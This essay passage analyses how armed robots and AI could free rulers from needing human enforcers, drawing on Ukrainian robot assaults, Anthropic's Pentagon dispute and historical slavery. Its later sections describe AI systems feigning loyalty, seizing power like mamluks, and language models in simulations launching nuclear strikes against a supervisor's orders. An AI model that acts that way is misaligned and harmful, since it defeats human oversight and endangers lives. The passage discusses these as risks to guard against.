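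Robots have also begun to attack without soldiers beside them. In November 2026, Russian sources reported an assault by 28 Ukrainian ground robots near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. According to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried anti-tank weapons and eight carried explosives to detonate at the Russian positions. Russian drones defeated them, but Axe (2026) notes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

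People operated the robots with launchers remotely, so such an army still depends on operators who could refuse to fire, though it may soon need fewer of them. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) describes a supply robot that drove itself for all but 1.4 kilometres of a 20-kilometre route. The unit that tested it wants one operator to supervise several vehicles. If one person could supervise seven armed robots, 28 robots would need four operators. A ruler could find four loyal people much more easily than 28, although each refusal would then stop seven robots.

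Fighting soldiers in trenches is also a different job from controlling a town. A ruler who wants the townspeople to stay alive and keep working needs enforcers who can search a house or break up a crowd without killing everyone there, and there is much less evidence that robots can do this.

Jamaica's planters relied on troops and warships from Britain. A ruler with his own machines would not need a foreign garrison, but he might need foreign chips, software or satellites. Ukrainian ground robots use Starlink, an American satellite network, but Militarnyi reports that self-driving software makes them less dependent on a constant connection. A chip supplier would also have less leverage than Britain had over Jamaica, because machines already in service would keep working for a while after sales stopped.

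Dependence on people's work is probably the hardest kind to remove, because it covers so many different jobs. AI agents can already do much of a programmer's work, but no country could yet run its farms, mines and power stations without people. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring the cost below $1. The robots would also have to become much better at manual work. With such robots, South Africa's mining companies could have replaced every striker in 1987 instead of only threatening to.

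Rulers have limited their violence because they needed people to work. Arendt thought Stalin's successors relaxed his terror because it was leading to "paralysis of the whole country", not to a revolt. If machines did the work, a ruler could keep up the terror without paralysing the economy.

### The muster example with machines

In the original example, it took more than 900 rebels to defeat 300 militiamen. Suppose one owner replaces the militia with 20 machines, each a match for 50 rebels. The slaves now need more than 1,000 rebels, which would take six estates of 200 people each, and the outcome no longer depends on how many free people turn out to help the owner.

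With machines, the owner could now defeat his free neighbours too, because their 300 militiamen are only as strong as 900 rebels. If he attacked them, their best hope would be an alliance with the slaves. The militia and the people of one estate would together be as strong as 1,100 rebels, enough to beat him.

The number of rebels needed now depends on who commands the machines. The table is based on the assumption that machines on opposite sides destroy each other one for one.

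| What happens to the 20 machines | Machines left to fight rebels | Rebels needed | Estates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner commands them all | 20 | More than 1,000 | 6 |
| Two owners command 10 each, and one stays out | 10 | More than 500 | 3 |
| A hacker turns 5 against the rest | 10 | More than 500 | 3 |
| Owners with 12 and 8 fight each other | 4 | More than 200 | 2 |

Quarrels among the rulers can therefore still help a revolt. In the original example, 200 of the 300 militiamen had to stay at home before two estates were enough. With machines, a quarrel between two owners has the same effect, but no such quarrel can happen if one person owns all the machines.

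If all 20 machines shared the same software, a single fault could stop them all at once. The household would then have only its own guns, and the people of a single estate could defeat it. Forethought warns that one AI project might design most of a country's military systems, and that a few weaknesses might then let a hacker take control of most of those systems.

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several companies and that no single person control enough machines to stage a coup. In the example, this would mean dividing the machines among several masters. They would again depend on one another somewhat, but this alone would not help the slaves, because the masters could still agree to keep them enslaved.

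### Suppliers who refuse

Machines also need people to build, repair and update them. One supplier, the AI company Anthropic, tested its power to refuse in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense asked it to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, the company's chief executive ruled out mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. DW reports that Amodei considered AI not yet reliable enough for deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control.

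According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), the Pentagon had said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions. But officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract and to use a Cold War law to make the company comply. The Pentagon later labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government could not punish Anthropic by ordering agencies to cut ties with it and telling military contractors to avoid unrelated business with it. The Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. In separate proceedings in September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain risk label on Anthropic, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon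 supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Anthropic's position resembles that of the high-caste sepoys in 1857, whom the British replaced with recruits from elsewhere. A government can do without one supplier if others will sell it something nearly as good. If every leading AI company refused the same use, the government would have a much harder time getting around them. Only a handful of companies make the most capable systems, so they could agree to refuse more easily than thousands of soldiers could, but a government would also have fewer people to threaten or bribe.

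### Machines that refuse or rebel

Engineers could also build machines that refuse some orders. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. But the law is often unclear when it matters most, as in a constitutional crisis where two authorities each say the other is acting illegally. Military leaders may also distrust a weapon that can refuse their orders.

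Machines that obeyed the law would not always protect the ruled, either. The Fugitive Slave Act was a valid federal law in the 1850s, and machines that followed it would have returned far more runaways than reluctant northern deputies did. Machines that always followed the law would remove the risk of a coup, but they would also remove that reluctance.

Outsiders would also struggle to check what a machine would do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a missile treaty between Washington and Moscow could tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring the neutrons it gave off. No comparable test can show whether an AI system is secretly loyal to someone, so citizens might have to trust whoever built it.

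The ruler might not be able to trust machine enforcers either. Egypt's mamluks took power for themselves, and Forethought describes how AI systems could do the same. Someone might stage a coup with systems that only pretended to be loyal, and then lose power to them. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models, most of them released in 2024, sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Those models are now old, and behavior in a simulation may not carry over to a real war, but the results suggest that a machine may disobey without siding with the people it threatens.

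A sultan's son could not inherit the mamluks' loyalty, but a ruler whose enforcers are machines might give his heir copies of the software that makes them obey. Any hidden flaw in that software would be in every copy, so the whole army might turn on the ruler at once. Such a revolt probably would not free the ruled, just as the mamluks' coup did not free Egypt's other slaves.

### Whether such a ruler would need legitimacy

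Even an unbeatable robot army might not make a hostile country worth ruling. Mines, pipelines and power lines are spread over a lot of ground, and people who live nearby can keep damaging them. Some people therefore think that legitimacy, meaning public acceptance of the ruler's right to govern, would matter as much as ever. Robots are no better than riflemen at persuading people to accept a government, so a ruler who lacked legitimacy could keep this infrastructure safe only by killing or expelling the people around it.

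Others reply that rulers needed popular support mainly because they needed people. A ruler who wants only metal and electricity can guard the mine with robots and use the metal to build more robots, without having to win over the nearest town.

Sparta and Jamaica count against the idea that rulers always need legitimacy among the ruled. Masters there needed support from their enforcers much more than from the ruled, and machines would replace those enforcers.

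Sabotage is a stronger objection. The rebels in Saint-Domingue did enormous damage with fire, and a modern power grid is also easy to damage. How much sabotage would limit a ruler depends on whether his machines could prevent or repair damage faster than people could cause it, which is very hard to predict. The objection is also little comfort to the ruled, because even if it holds, a ruler willing to kill or expel them could do without their support.

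### When people's work has no value

Slave owners had a financial reason to keep slaves alive. Suppose a worker costs $80 a year to keep and does work that would otherwise cost the owner $200. The owner gains $120 a year, so at 10 per cent interest the worker is worth $1,200 to him. If a machine can do the same work for $100 a year, the gain falls to $20 and the worker's value to $200. If the machine costs $60, the owner loses $20 a year by keeping the worker.

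This protection was already weak in the Caribbean while slave ships kept bringing replacements, although owners still had to buy them. Cheap robots could make the ruled economically worthless to their ruler. The ruler would then resemble Lipsitz and Kritzer's conqueror, who wants land or minerals and has no use for the people living there.

Rulers might still support people they did not need. Families and governments already look after many people who cannot work, and if machines produced enormous wealth, feeding everyone would cost a ruler very little. Some oil-rich monarchies give their citizens generous benefits while foreign workers do much of the labour. But their rulers still need human soldiers and police, so their generosity is weak evidence of what a ruler with machine enforcers would do.

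Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment" people may live well but have less and less say in what happens. In "absolute disempowerment" they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. People with no influence could not be sure of avoiding the second outcome even if they began in the first.

### Where the comparison with slavery fails

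Slaves started with almost nothing they could use against their masters. Most people today have some property and legal rights, and many can vote, join a union or sue their government. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns even 1 per cent of the world's income. She also describes ways AI could spread power more widely. For example, competition between companies could give ordinary people better and better AI systems, and AI could make direct democracy easier.

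People can also act before governments stop needing them. Governments in 2026 depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so citizens can demand limits on military AI while a strike or a refusal to serve would still hurt the state. Slaves in the American South had no comparable chance to influence the patrol laws.

However, the rights to vote and own property, like a slave's marriage, are worth little if judges and police will not uphold them. If machines carried out court orders only when one commander approved, citizens might be unable to exercise any of the rights they still legally held. Hadshar adds that AI could change a country so fast that elections every few years would have little influence.

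The powerful also have more to fear from one another than slave owners did. A planter in Virginia gained from the laws that protected his neighbour's ownership of slaves, because they protected his own too. A politician, general or company head today could lose everything if a rival gained sole command of a robot army. Forethought argues that this gives even powerful people a reason to support safeguards now, while none of them knows who would win.
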